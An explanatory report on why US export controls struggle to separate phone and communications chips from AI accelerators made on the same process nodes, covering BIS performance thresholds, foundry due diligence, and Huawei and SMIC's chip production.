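# Why export controls that exempt mobile and communications chips on the same process node can be hard to enforce

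## How phone chips and AI chips come off the same production line

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before supplying certain goods or technologies to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, including chips that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make with American tools. The controls have mostly left Chinese customers free to buy phone processors, modems (which connect a phone to the mobile network) and many chips for cars and televisions, although the same factories make them with the same technology.

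US law has never contained a mobile exemption, though people sometimes describe the rules that way. The carve-out for phone and communications chips results from performance thresholds, government letters to particular factories, and ways for a manufacturer to show that a chip is not an AI chip. The US government has changed the boundary several times, most recently through a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives more weight to where a chip's designer has its headquarters.

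An export control that exempts mobile and communications chips works only if someone can tell them apart from AI chips before they ship. How hard that is depends on how companies make the two kinds of chip.

### One process, thousands of products

Chip factories work on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a chip. They build transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the wiring between them in layers, repeatedly depositing a film, projecting a pattern onto it with light, and etching away what the pattern leaves exposed. Each rectangle of circuitry cut from the finished wafer is called a die.

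A process node is one generation of this technology, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number is a label, and nothing on a 7 nm chip has to measure seven nanometers, which makes a node awkward to define in law. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) defines "16/14 nanometer node" by reference to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap. Its rule also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it.

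The masks determine which chip a production line makes. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one design, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. If the factory swaps the set of masks, it can make a different chip with the same machines and much the same steps.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. It offers its 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 nm processes for AI accelerators, which are chips built mainly for the arithmetic of AI models. It offers all of these processes for smartphone chips too, and most of them for car chips. Customers have used the 7 nm family for 5G equipment, data-center processors, consumer electronics and vehicles, according to TSMC's account of 2025. TSMC has a commercial reason to serve this mixture of markets, because when one slumps, orders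 from another keep expensive machines busy.

TSMC sells a few process variants tuned for high-performance computing, such as N4X and N3X, but an AI chip does not need them. TSMC made Apple's A16 phone processor and Nvidia's H100 AI accelerator, both from 2022, on versions of the same 5 nm process family. Apple says the A16 has nearly 16 billion transistors, and Nvidia says the H100 has 80 billion.

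A regulator can use a chip's process node to judge whether it could be an AI chip. Most leading AI chips use 7 nm or smaller, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, so a chip made on an old 40 nm process is unlikely to be one. But the node does little to distinguish AI chips from other advanced chips. Even the 16 and 14 nm processes, now about ten years old, are still used to make chips for phones, televisions and cars, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

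### What differs on the silicon and around it

A phone's main chip is usually a system-on-chip (SoC), which puts the processor, graphics, camera functions, a small AI unit and often the modem on one piece of silicon. It differs physically from a typical AI accelerator in several ways, some easier to see than others.

| Feature | Phone SoC | AI accelerator | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Small, usually one | Often near the largest size a machine can print; sometimes several | On the wafer, or inside an opened package |
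| Matrix arithmetic | One block among many | Much of the computing area | In the design file, or under a microscope |
| Memory | Ordinary memory, often on top of the SoC | Usually high-bandwidth memory beside the processor | In the package |
| Links to other processors | Few, since a phone has one main chip | Many fast ones | Partly in the package; speed only in the design or by testing |
| Packaging | Thin and compact | Large base with very fine wiring | In the package |

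AI accelerators differ from phone chips mainly in how much matrix arithmetic they can do. Training or running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the basic step is to multiply two numbers and add a third (D = A × B + C). An accelerator has a great many units that do this in parallel, while a phone SoC has fewer, which it uses for tasks such as sharpening photographs or recognizing speech. Because the difference is one of quantity, US rules use one figure for total processing performance and another for performance relative to die area.

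Those units sit idle while they wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. BIS treats memory as controlled HBM if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its package or stack.

Putting HBM next to a processor takes a special form of packaging, the step that mounts a die, protects it and gives it electrical connections. TSMC's CoWoS method sets processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a base layer with extremely fine wiring. Since 2024 TSMC has produced versions with interposers of roughly 3,000 square millimeters, 3.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For phones, TSMC offers a different method, InFO-PoP, which combines the SoC and ordinary memory in one compact stack.

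HBM and a large interposer are therefore strong signs of an AI chip or something close to it, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a chip isn't for AI. Nvidia's L40S, for example, is a data-center accelerator that uses ordinary graphics memory. A large die is a less reliable sign, because processors for servers and game consoles can also have one. A laboratory can open a finished chip and photograph its layout, but by then the manufacturer has already made the chip and probably shipped it.

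### From design file to device

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants a 7 nm processor and says it is for phones. The company employs engineers but owns no factory, which is normal. A designer draws the circuit, a foundry makes the dies, and often a third company packages them. The three may be in different countries (Exame, 2026).

The designer lays out the circuit using commercial software and a design kit, a set of files from the foundry that describe what its process can produce. The result is a layout file with the shapes for every layer. At this stage the designer knows nearly everything that matters to an export regulator, including the chip's arithmetic speed, the memory it needs and the customer who asked for it, but a designer that wants a forbidden AI chip has a strong incentive to describe it as something else.

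The foundry uses the design file to make masks, then uses the masks to print chips on wafers. It knows the node for certain because it runs the process, and it can measure the die, so it can calculate the maximum number of transistors. If a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 80 square millimeters holds at most 8 billion. It is harder for the foundry to establish what the transistors do. Contracts may forbid it to analyze a customer's confidential design file, and even if it can analyze the file, the chip's performance can be difficult to judge, as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its 2025 rule.

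That confidentiality is central to the foundry business. TSMC has promised since 1987 never to compete with its customers, and calls this commitment the foundation of their trust. Designers share their most valuable secrets on that understanding. A foundry that began inspecting layouts to determine each chip's real purpose would risk losing some of that trust, along with orders from customers who had done nothing wrong.

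Some foundries then package the chips themselves, while others send the wafers to a packaging company, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The OSAT knows how many dies go into each package and whether HBM is included, but a foundry that has only shipped wafers does not. BIS has described how a buyer could exploit this by ordering a die that looks too small to be a leading AI chip, then paying an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the legal threshold. This can work without either company seeing the whole scheme. The foundry and the OSAT have to exchange information to get a transistor count for the finished product.

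Finally, a device maker solders the chip into a phone or a server. Only then is the chip's use obvious, and by that point the foundry is several transactions away. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC wrote that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips and for what. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) appeared months after AI chips made by TSMC were found to have reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries.

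US regulators have nonetheless put most of the checking on the foundry. BIS's reason was that very few companies can make chips this advanced, while the designers and OSATs they deal with are far more numerous. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, likewise concludes that the 2025 rule places the heaviest compliance duties on foundries. This makes sense administratively, but it requires foundries to judge chips without knowing what the chips do.

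### How US rules reach a factory in Taiwan or South Korea

The basic tool of US export controls is the license. Where the rules require one, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for a decision before shipping. BIS may approve or refuse the application, so the requirement is not itself a ban, but a long wait can have much the same effect on a product with a short life.

US export controls rely mainly on two kinds of list. The Commerce Control List covers items, each with a code and a technical definition. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090.a. Exporters normally classify their own goods against this list, so a false performance figure from a chip designer can do great damage. The Entity List names companies and other parties. A supplier needs a license to send them items under US jurisdiction, in many cases even items it could sell to neighboring companies without one.

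The foreign direct product rule extends both lists to goods made abroad, including in Taiwan. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, and never sent through the United States can still fall under US control if it is the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* adds that this includes the output of a plant whose essential production equipment comes under the rule.

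Advanced chips almost always meet that condition. TSMC and Samsung, the large South Korean chipmaker, rely heavily on machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (Liu, 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). American firms also hold a commanding position in design software.

A chip from a TSMC factory needs a license only if it also meets a second trigger, such as the chip's performance together with its destination, or the identity of the buyer. In October 2023, for instance, BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced computing chips to the Entity List with a footnote 4 marking, which extends the controls to chips made in foreign factories. Foundries then needed a license before sending such chips to those entities or anyone acting for them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *more products and countries added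 to export restrictions on advanced chips* records.

A foreign chipmaker has strong reasons to comply. TSMC lists penalties, the denial of export permits and a halt to production of the affected goods among the consequences of a violation. The US government can also make a chipmaker's factories harder to run. In 2025 it withdrew the standing permission that let TSMC, Samsung and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix send American equipment to their own plants in China. Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and maintenance, and analysts told Liu they feared disruption if licenses came too slowly.

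### An order from a Chinese designer

The foundry receives the Shanghai company's order, searches the Entity List and finds no match, but the company could be buying for someone else. The foundry knows the chip's node and die size. The customer's datasheet gives a performance figure well below the AI threshold, and the customer says the chip will go into phones.

If the foundry accepts a false datasheet, AI chips reach China and the foundry may have broken US law. If it holds an order whose datasheet is true, a phone maker waits for parts that the US government did not intend to block. Both mistakes are expensive for a foundry such as TSMC, which in 2025 earned 9% of its revenue from customers headquartered in China and 29% from smartphone chips for all customers.

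Since January 2025, US rules have presumed that an advanced-node chip is a controlled AI chip unless the foundry or OSAT has the evidence the rules require to show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the evidence it accepts for Chinese designs. TSMC's guidance now calls for closer checks on a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging provider and shipping routes, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. These checks can reveal a great deal about the buyer but little about how much matrix arithmetic the chip can do, so the foundry still depends heavily on the designer for that information.

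## 2019 to 2023: rules that name customers and rules that measure performance

### Stopping every chip for one customer

The United States tried to keep nearly all chips from one company before it tried to distinguish AI chips from phone chips. On May 16, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, on the Entity List together with 68 affiliates. These included HiSilicon, which designs Huawei's chips, and Huawei Device, its phone business. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a US indictment on 13 counts, including alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. AI was not among the stated reasons. Suppliers now needed a license to send the listed companies anything under US jurisdiction, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

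The listing alone did little about chips that TSMC made for HiSilicon in Taiwan, because most of them were not under US jurisdiction. BIS addressed this in two steps. The first, in May 2020, extended the license requirement to items that foreign plants made with certain American technology. Kelley Drye's *Expansion of U.S. Huawei Restrictions* explains that this version was limited to items based on software or technology that Huawei itself had produced or developed. Huawei could therefore still buy chips designed by other companies.

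BIS closed that route in August. Under its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), a supplier needs a license if it knows that a foreign-made item covered by the rule will go into any part, component or equipment that a listed Huawei company produces, buys or orders. It also needs one if such a company takes part in the deal, for instance as purchaser or end user. The requirement doesn't depend on the type of chip, so a modem, a phone processor and an AI accelerator all need a license if they are for Huawei.

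The rule quickly affected phones. Huawei had reportedly ordered 15 million Kirin 9000 processors from TSMC but received only 8.8 million before the rule cut off supply, according to PhoneArena's *Qualcomm can supply some non 5G chips to Huawei*. Huawei had also meant to use the chip in 5G base stations. Certain items already in production could still ship until September 14, according to EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Department Imposes New Restrictions on Huawei*, and the supply stopped after that date.

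A foundry can easily apply a rule of this kind because it only needs to know who the customer is. It does not have to calculate anything or inspect a design file. But a customer can order through somebody else. BIS added Huawei's affiliates to the list because it believed Huawei would otherwise use them to get around the listing, and by August 2020 the number of listed Huawei companies had grown from 69 to 153. Still, BIS can only list companies it already knows about, and in 2024 an order from the Chinese designer Sophgo showed how much this limit matters.

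### 4G chips but not 5G chips

The August 2020 rule also made an early attempt to distinguish between communications chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its presumption of denial for Huawei but made an exception for less advanced telecom technology. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to US Technology Abroad* (2020), the new wording makes the technology's "sophistication and capabilities" a factor in reviewing applications. BIS decides case by case on foreign-made items that can support telecom systems and devices only below the 5G level, such as 4G or 3G. Its published guidance confirms that all other applications under this part of the rule face the presumption of denial.

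In November 2020 the American phone-chip designer Qualcomm received a US license to sell to Huawei, which it had stopped supplying in September. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the license covered "a number of products, which includes some 4G products", and would say only that the 4G products were related to mobile devices (*Qualcomm receives US permission to sell 4G chips to Huawei*, carried by ABS-CBN News). An executive at one of Huawei's suppliers told Li (2020), in *Qualcomm Gets US Permit to Sell 4G Chips to Huawei, Source Says*, that a license for 5G chips was still not available.

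The 4G line gives foundries and customs officers a clear technical test. A modem either supports the 5G standard or it doesn't, its datasheet shows which, and anyone with the right equipment can check by connecting it to a network.

But it indicates almost nothing about computing power. Huawei's P50 Pro phone of 2021 used a 4G-only version of the Snapdragon 888, Qualcomm's flagship processor at the time, made on a 5 nm process. The chip still had the graphics and AI units of a top phone. The rule blocked 5G, which mattered for Huawei's mobile business, and let the rest through. That made sense for a policy about telecom equipment but would have been useless for one about AI.

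The license also had modest commercial value. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, expected a "limited impact" because buyers were moving to 5G phones (NDTV, 2020). PhoneArena mentions speculation about another boundary, a license for TSMC to supply Huawei with chips made at 28 nm and older processes. The US government later reportedly revoked both Qualcomm's and Intel's licenses (*Qualcomm and Intel can't sell chips to Huawei anymore, report claims*). Because these permissions were licenses, the government could withdraw them without changing any general rule.

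### October 2022: fast arithmetic and fast links

By 2022 the US government was worried about China's overall access to AI computing. On October 7 of that year, BIS created control-list entry 3A090, which identified chips by their characteristics and applied to any buyer in China.

A chip fell under the entry only if it met both of two thresholds. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than ordinary working memory. Engineers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so a fast link is a good sign that a chip is meant for that work. Phone chips have little need for such links, so the second threshold also helped keep them outside the rule.

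But a designer could avoid the control by slowing down the links between chips without changing anything else. Nvidia's A100 accelerator scored 4,992 on computing power and had links of 600 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia offered the A800, which had the same computing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links make training take longer, but programmers can arrange the work so that the chips communicate less.

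A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reported that chips below the old thresholds could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, so it dropped the transfer rate from 3A090. (In one reply to public comments, the bureau wrote that the parameter remains, but the new text of the entry doesn't include it.) The change extended the controls to the A800, but it also removed the most obvious difference between phone chips and AI chips from the criteria.

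BIS also needed to define an "operation", which commenters complained the 2022 rule had not done. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third can count as one operation or two, so the same chip could score 2,400 or 4,800 depending on the counting method.

### The October 2023 formulas

The replacement measure, total processing performance (TPP), settles the counting:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip**

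MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. Chips can generally do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

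Further conventions prevent manipulation of the TPP figure. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS counts the highest resulting TPP. The peak rate is the highest that the manufacturer advertises. Many accelerators can also skip zeros in suitable data, and their makers often advertise the doubled speed, but BIS uses the speed without skipping.

The second measure relates performance to silicon:

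**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

BIS added the density measure because a buyer could otherwise replace one large forbidden chip with several smaller ones that together were just as powerful. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which all advanced processes use. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old production line, though adding extra silicon made on an advanced process does lower it.

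The two measures define two levels of control:

| Entry | TPP | | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | and | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | and | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | and | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 6.04. It is therefore just above both the TPP threshold of 4,800 and the performance density threshold of 5.92.

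Exporters need a license to ship data-center chips in 3A090.a to China, and BIS presumes it will deny the application. For those in 3A090.b, BIS created a lighter procedure called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment under a purchase order, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to object. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

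The 2023 rule still depended partly on who the customer was. BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it extended the license requirement to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another Group D:5 country. A foundry therefore had to know both what a chip could do and who owned the company that ordered it.

### The clauses that leave phone chips free

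None of the entries in the table mentions phones. A phone chip stays outside 3A090 because its TPP is too low. Note 2 to the entry also excludes any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters."

The note matters more for future phones than for current ones. Suppose a phone processor has a die of 110 square millimeters and an AI unit that performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,600 and its density is 14.5, which would put it in 3A090.a with the most powerful AI chips. Note 2 exempts it unless the AI unit reaches 600 trillion operations per second, a TPP of 4,800. BIS said the note was meant to keep the new thresholds from capturing more and more chips unrelated to data centers. Exporters of consumer chips that reach 4,800, such as the most powerful gaming graphics processors, can use the notification procedure.

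"Designed or marketed" is the weakest wording in the entry. An engineer can calculate TPP and density, but a chip's market depends on its designer's intent and how it is advertised, and a foundry sees neither. A chip designed for one market can also be bought for another, as when a laboratory buys gaming cards in bulk. BIS seems to have recognized the problem, since it asked the public how to define such chips "more specifically". The ceiling of 4,800 limits the performance a buyer can get from one falsely described chip, but not from a large purchase of them.

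Two other provisions can look like a communications exemption. When a company asked how to classify a router or switch component that reaches the 3A090 thresholds, BIS replied that it had not intended the 2022 controls to apply to telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it. This reply is the closest BIS came to the popular idea of a carve-out, but its legal reasoning is narrower. BIS does not classify routers and switches as computers, so the entry for computers containing AI chips does not apply to them. BIS added that its entries for encryption equipment might still cover some of these products.

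The other is License Exception Consumer Communications Devices, which applies to destinations such as Cuba, not China, though its name suggests a mobile exemption. In 2023 BIS extended it to chips in the entry 3A991.p, which begins at 8 trillion operations per second and so includes many phone processors. These chips carry only anti-terrorism controls, which do not in themselves require a license for China, so an ordinary Chinese phone maker needs no exception to buy them.

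### A phone chip beside Nvidia's H20 and H100

Real chips make the thresholds easier to judge. The phone chip below is typical of recent ones, and its AI unit performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The others are Nvidia's H100 and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic hardware disabled.

| | Phone SoC | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H100 |
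|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 40 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 320 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Die area (mm²) | 110 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Status under the 2023 thresholds | Free | Free | 3A090.a |

The phone chip and the H20 have the same performance density. One number comes from a small die with a small AI unit, the other from a huge die that Nvidia has deliberately left underused. Density alone cannot tell a regulator which of them belongs in a data center. Total performance can: the H20 has more than seven times the TPP of the phone chip. (The phone's graphics unit would add something to its 320, since TPP covers the whole chip, but it would have to add four times as much again to reach even the lowest threshold.)

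The H20 also shows how precisely a designer can keep a chip below the thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under the 3.2 that would have put it in 3A090.b.2. It still has high-bandwidth memory and fast links, which are valuable for running large models but are not measured by the 2023 thresholds.

Total performance has its own weakness, since someone can change it after the die leaves the foundry. Joining identical dies multiplies the TPP without changing the density. Eight phone dies like the one in the table would have a combined TPP of 2,560 and a density of 2.9, enough to fall under 3A090.b if the product is for data centers. Fifteen would have a combined TPP of 4,800, enough to fall under 3A090.a.

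Nobody would build an accelerator that way, because most of a phone die does other things. But a die with one tenth of the H100's arithmetic performance on one tenth of its area would measure about 81 square millimeters, less than the phone chip, and contain about 8 billion transistors, half as many as Apple's A16. With a TPP of 1,583, it would fall below every threshold. Two of these dies in one package would have a TPP of about 3,170 at a performance density of 19.4, which would make the package a 3A090.a chip. A foundry that made only the dies would have produced something that resembles a phone chip in size, transistor count and even performance.

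### Why BIS measured performance, and what companies wanted

BIS explained in the 2023 rule why it did not trust exemptions based on use, such as one for any chip that goes into a phone or other civilian product. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, has made it much harder to identify sales that will serve only civilian purposes. A chip's performance, however, stays the same whoever ends up with it. BIS was also concerned about the training of large AI models that could help with weapons design, targeting or military planning, and training such models depends heavily on how much arithmetic the chips can do.

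BIS had received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule. Several commenters argued for leaving ordinary commercial products out. One warned that the United States would struggle to keep its technological lead if it acted alone and stopped companies from selling consumer technologies worldwide. Another pointed out that American firms often spend their Chinese revenue on research, which helps them stay ahead of Chinese competitors. A third predicted that controls on less sensitive products would lead foreign manufacturers to replace American tools and software, weakening the dependence on which US jurisdiction rests.

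Another complaint was that the rules were too complex. A small company that does not understand a technical rule may break it by accident, or refuse legal sales to be safe. At a chip foundry with thousands of products, such overcaution would affect phone and car chips first, because there are so many of them.

BIS agreed that trade with China was important, said it wanted controls that did not impair civilian trade, and conceded that focused controls can be more complicated than broad ones. But it did not accept a general exemption for civilian products. One commenter had asked BIS to exempt computers and circuit boards that contain a single controlled chip, provided nobody had put it there to evade the license requirement. BIS refused because buyers could then obtain controlled chips by importing them inside other products.

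BIS makes a stronger case for measuring chip performance than for its ability to enforce rules based on those measurements, because a company that wants a forbidden chip can understate the chip's speed as easily as it can lie about how the chip will be used.

### Red Flag 19, the first guide for foundries

A foundry that doubts a customer's figures needs a criterion it can check itself. BIS published a first version of one in October 2023 as number 19 in its list of red flags, which are warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead. This red flag applies when a foundry with an advanced production line knows that it is making a chip for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the finished product will contain both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors.

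BIS wanted criteria that a foundry already knows or can easily find out, and that point strongly to a controlled chip. It gave foundries two ways to count transistors:

- **From the area.** The foundry calculates the most transistors that could fit on the die. The result may be far too high, but if it is below 50 billion, the die certainly is too.
- **From the design file.** In borderline cases, the foundry can run standard verification software on the layout to estimate the real number.

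Most phone chips pass the area test. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 110 square millimeters holds at most 11 billion transistors, and the foundry can confirm this without the customer's help.

A foundry that encounters a red flag can ask the customer for more information, and may proceed if it positively determines that the chip is outside the control. It can also apply to BIS for a license, although BIS encouraged foundries to try to resolve the red flag themselves first. A Chinese equivalent of the H20 would raise a red flag because of its 80 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but the foundry could then determine that the chip is outside the control based on its TPP. The foundry would usually have to rely on the designer again for that figure.

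The flag also misses many powerful chips. Because it requires both criteria, it would not apply to an accelerator like Nvidia's L40S, which has about 76 billion transistors and a TPP of more than 5,800 but uses ordinary graphics memory. The threshold of 50 billion transistors would also exclude a chip with 60 percent of the H100's transistors and processing performance. Such a chip would have about 48 billion transistors and a TPP of roughly 9,500, nearly twice the level at which 3A090.a begins. In January 2025 BIS introduced a lower threshold of 30 billion.

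Packaging causes the most trouble. A foundry that knows several of its dies will go into one package must add up their transistors, but it doesn't have to count other manufacturers' dies. The red flag doesn't apply if the foundry doesn't know about the package, or about the memory that a packaging company will later place beside the die.

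## From 2023: Huawei phone chips and AI chips at one Chinese foundry

BIS wrote its 2022 and 2023 performance thresholds for chips that cross a border, so they have little practical effect on what a Chinese factory makes for Chinese customers. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, can therefore switch an advanced production line between phone chips and AI chips as far as its machines and materials allow. Its record since 2023 is the best available evidence of how much the two products have in common.

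### Three generations of 7 nm

In late August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without saying what processor was inside. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, had opened one of the phones and found the Kirin 9000S, a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. The phone also had 5G, though US licenses had allowed Qualcomm to sell Huawei only chips without it.

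SMIC made the Kirin 9000s with its second-generation 7 nm process, N+2. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, N+2 was the most advanced process TechInsights had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV machines print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export restrictions keep them out of China.

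SMIC was making AI chips with similar technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, SMIC made the main die of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator on N+1, the process before N+2. In early 2024, three people told Potkin and Zhu that a single facility produced both Ascend and Kirin chips (*AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*, 2024). Huawei also had a large stock of Ascend dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary. The lack of EUV machines held back both product lines. Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024) reports that Huawei was designing its next two Ascend processors around 7 nm as well, and that its phone processors faced similar constraints.

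The next process, N+3, appeared in a phone first. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took the same chip apart and measured a die of about 140 square millimeters with 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than on TSMC's N6 process. The research group Epoch AI says Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip also uses N+3 and that one version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, only months after the phone came out.

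### What carries over, and what does not

SMIC can make both products with the same machines and the same recipe, meaning the sequence of steps and settings that turns a blank wafer into circuits. The recipe is laborious because, without EUV, SMIC's machines cannot print lines close enough together, so the foundry has to multiply them. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints guide lines 128 nm apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two narrow lines for each one. Repeating the process leaves four lines for each original, about 32 nm apart. These become the upright silicon fins that form the transistors in both phone and AI chips. The upper wiring layers depend more on the chip's design and can differ greatly even between two phone chips made on the same process.

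Experience making phone chips also helps a foundry make AI chips on the same process. Each batch of wafers helps engineers find the causes of defects and raise the yield, the share of dies that work. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compare Huawei's role at SMIC to Apple's at TSMC, where large orders for phone chips help each new process mature. They expected SMIC to be able to make large AI dies in about two years. Potkin and Zhu's report suggests that SMIC did so sooner, though with poor yields.

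Some of the expertise belongs to the chip designer. Huawei's HiSilicon designs both the Kirin phone chips and the Ascend AI chips, and the AI unit in the Kirin 9030 is an Ascend design. Manufacturing processes can also be transferred between companies. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its competitor Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction.

Masks do not carry over from one chip to another, but a new set is a manageable expense if the designer stays at the same foundry. Changing foundries takes more work because each has its own design kit. The designer must revise the layout, wait for a trial batch and have customers test the result. This often takes months, according to a product director at a Shenzhen chip company quoted in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报).

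The phone and AI chips also differ in packaging. The Kirin 9030 comes in the usual stacked phone package, without a silicon interposer. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SMIC's phone business does not supply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

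Huawei has partly designed around the shortage. One version of the Ascend 950 probably uses memory similar to the low-power type in phones, with half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. This design suits the stage when a model reads the user's prompt, because that requires more arithmetic per byte moved. Epoch AI estimates that this version will account for 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend processors Huawei makes in 2026.

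### Good dies from the same wafer

A large die costs a foundry more than its area suggests. Fewer fit on a round wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. Two standard approximations capture this:

**Dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)**

**Yield ≈ e^(−D × A)**

Here A is the die area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. The first formula divides the area of a 300 mm wafer by the die area, then subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. The second gives the chance that a die has no fatal defect.

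The Kirin 9000S has an area of 107 square millimeters, according to Gizmochina, which cites TechInsights. Epoch AI puts each of the two logic dies in an Ascend 910C at about 665 square millimeters, and each of the two in an Ascend 950 at about 400. Patel and colleagues had heard in 2023 that the defect density for N+2 was about 0.14, presumably per square centimeter. They call this hearsay, and the defect density for N+3 may well differ, so the results below are only illustrative.

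| | Kirin 9000S | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one die (mm²) | 107 | 665 | 400 |
| Dies per wafer | 596 | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 86% | 39% | 57% |
| Good dies per wafer | 513 | 32 | 82 |
| Good dies from 10,000 wafers a month | 5.1 million | 320,000 | 820,000 |
| Processors from those dies | 5.1 million | 160,000 | 410,000 |

The 910C die is about six times as large as the phone die, but a wafer yields only one sixteenth as many good 910C dies as good phone dies. The loss may be smaller in practice, because chipmakers can switch off the faulty parts of a large AI die and sell it as a slower model. According to 经济观察报, Chinese companies commonly do this.

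The formula may also explain why some analysts describe SMIC's yields as good and others as terrible. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* (2025) reports an estimated yield of 30% for AI chips. For a die of 665 square millimeters, that implies about 0.18 defects per square centimeter. At that defect density, 82% of the phone dies would work. A supply-chain source similarly told 经济观察报 in November 2026 that small dies were close to ideal yields, while large AI dies needed more time.

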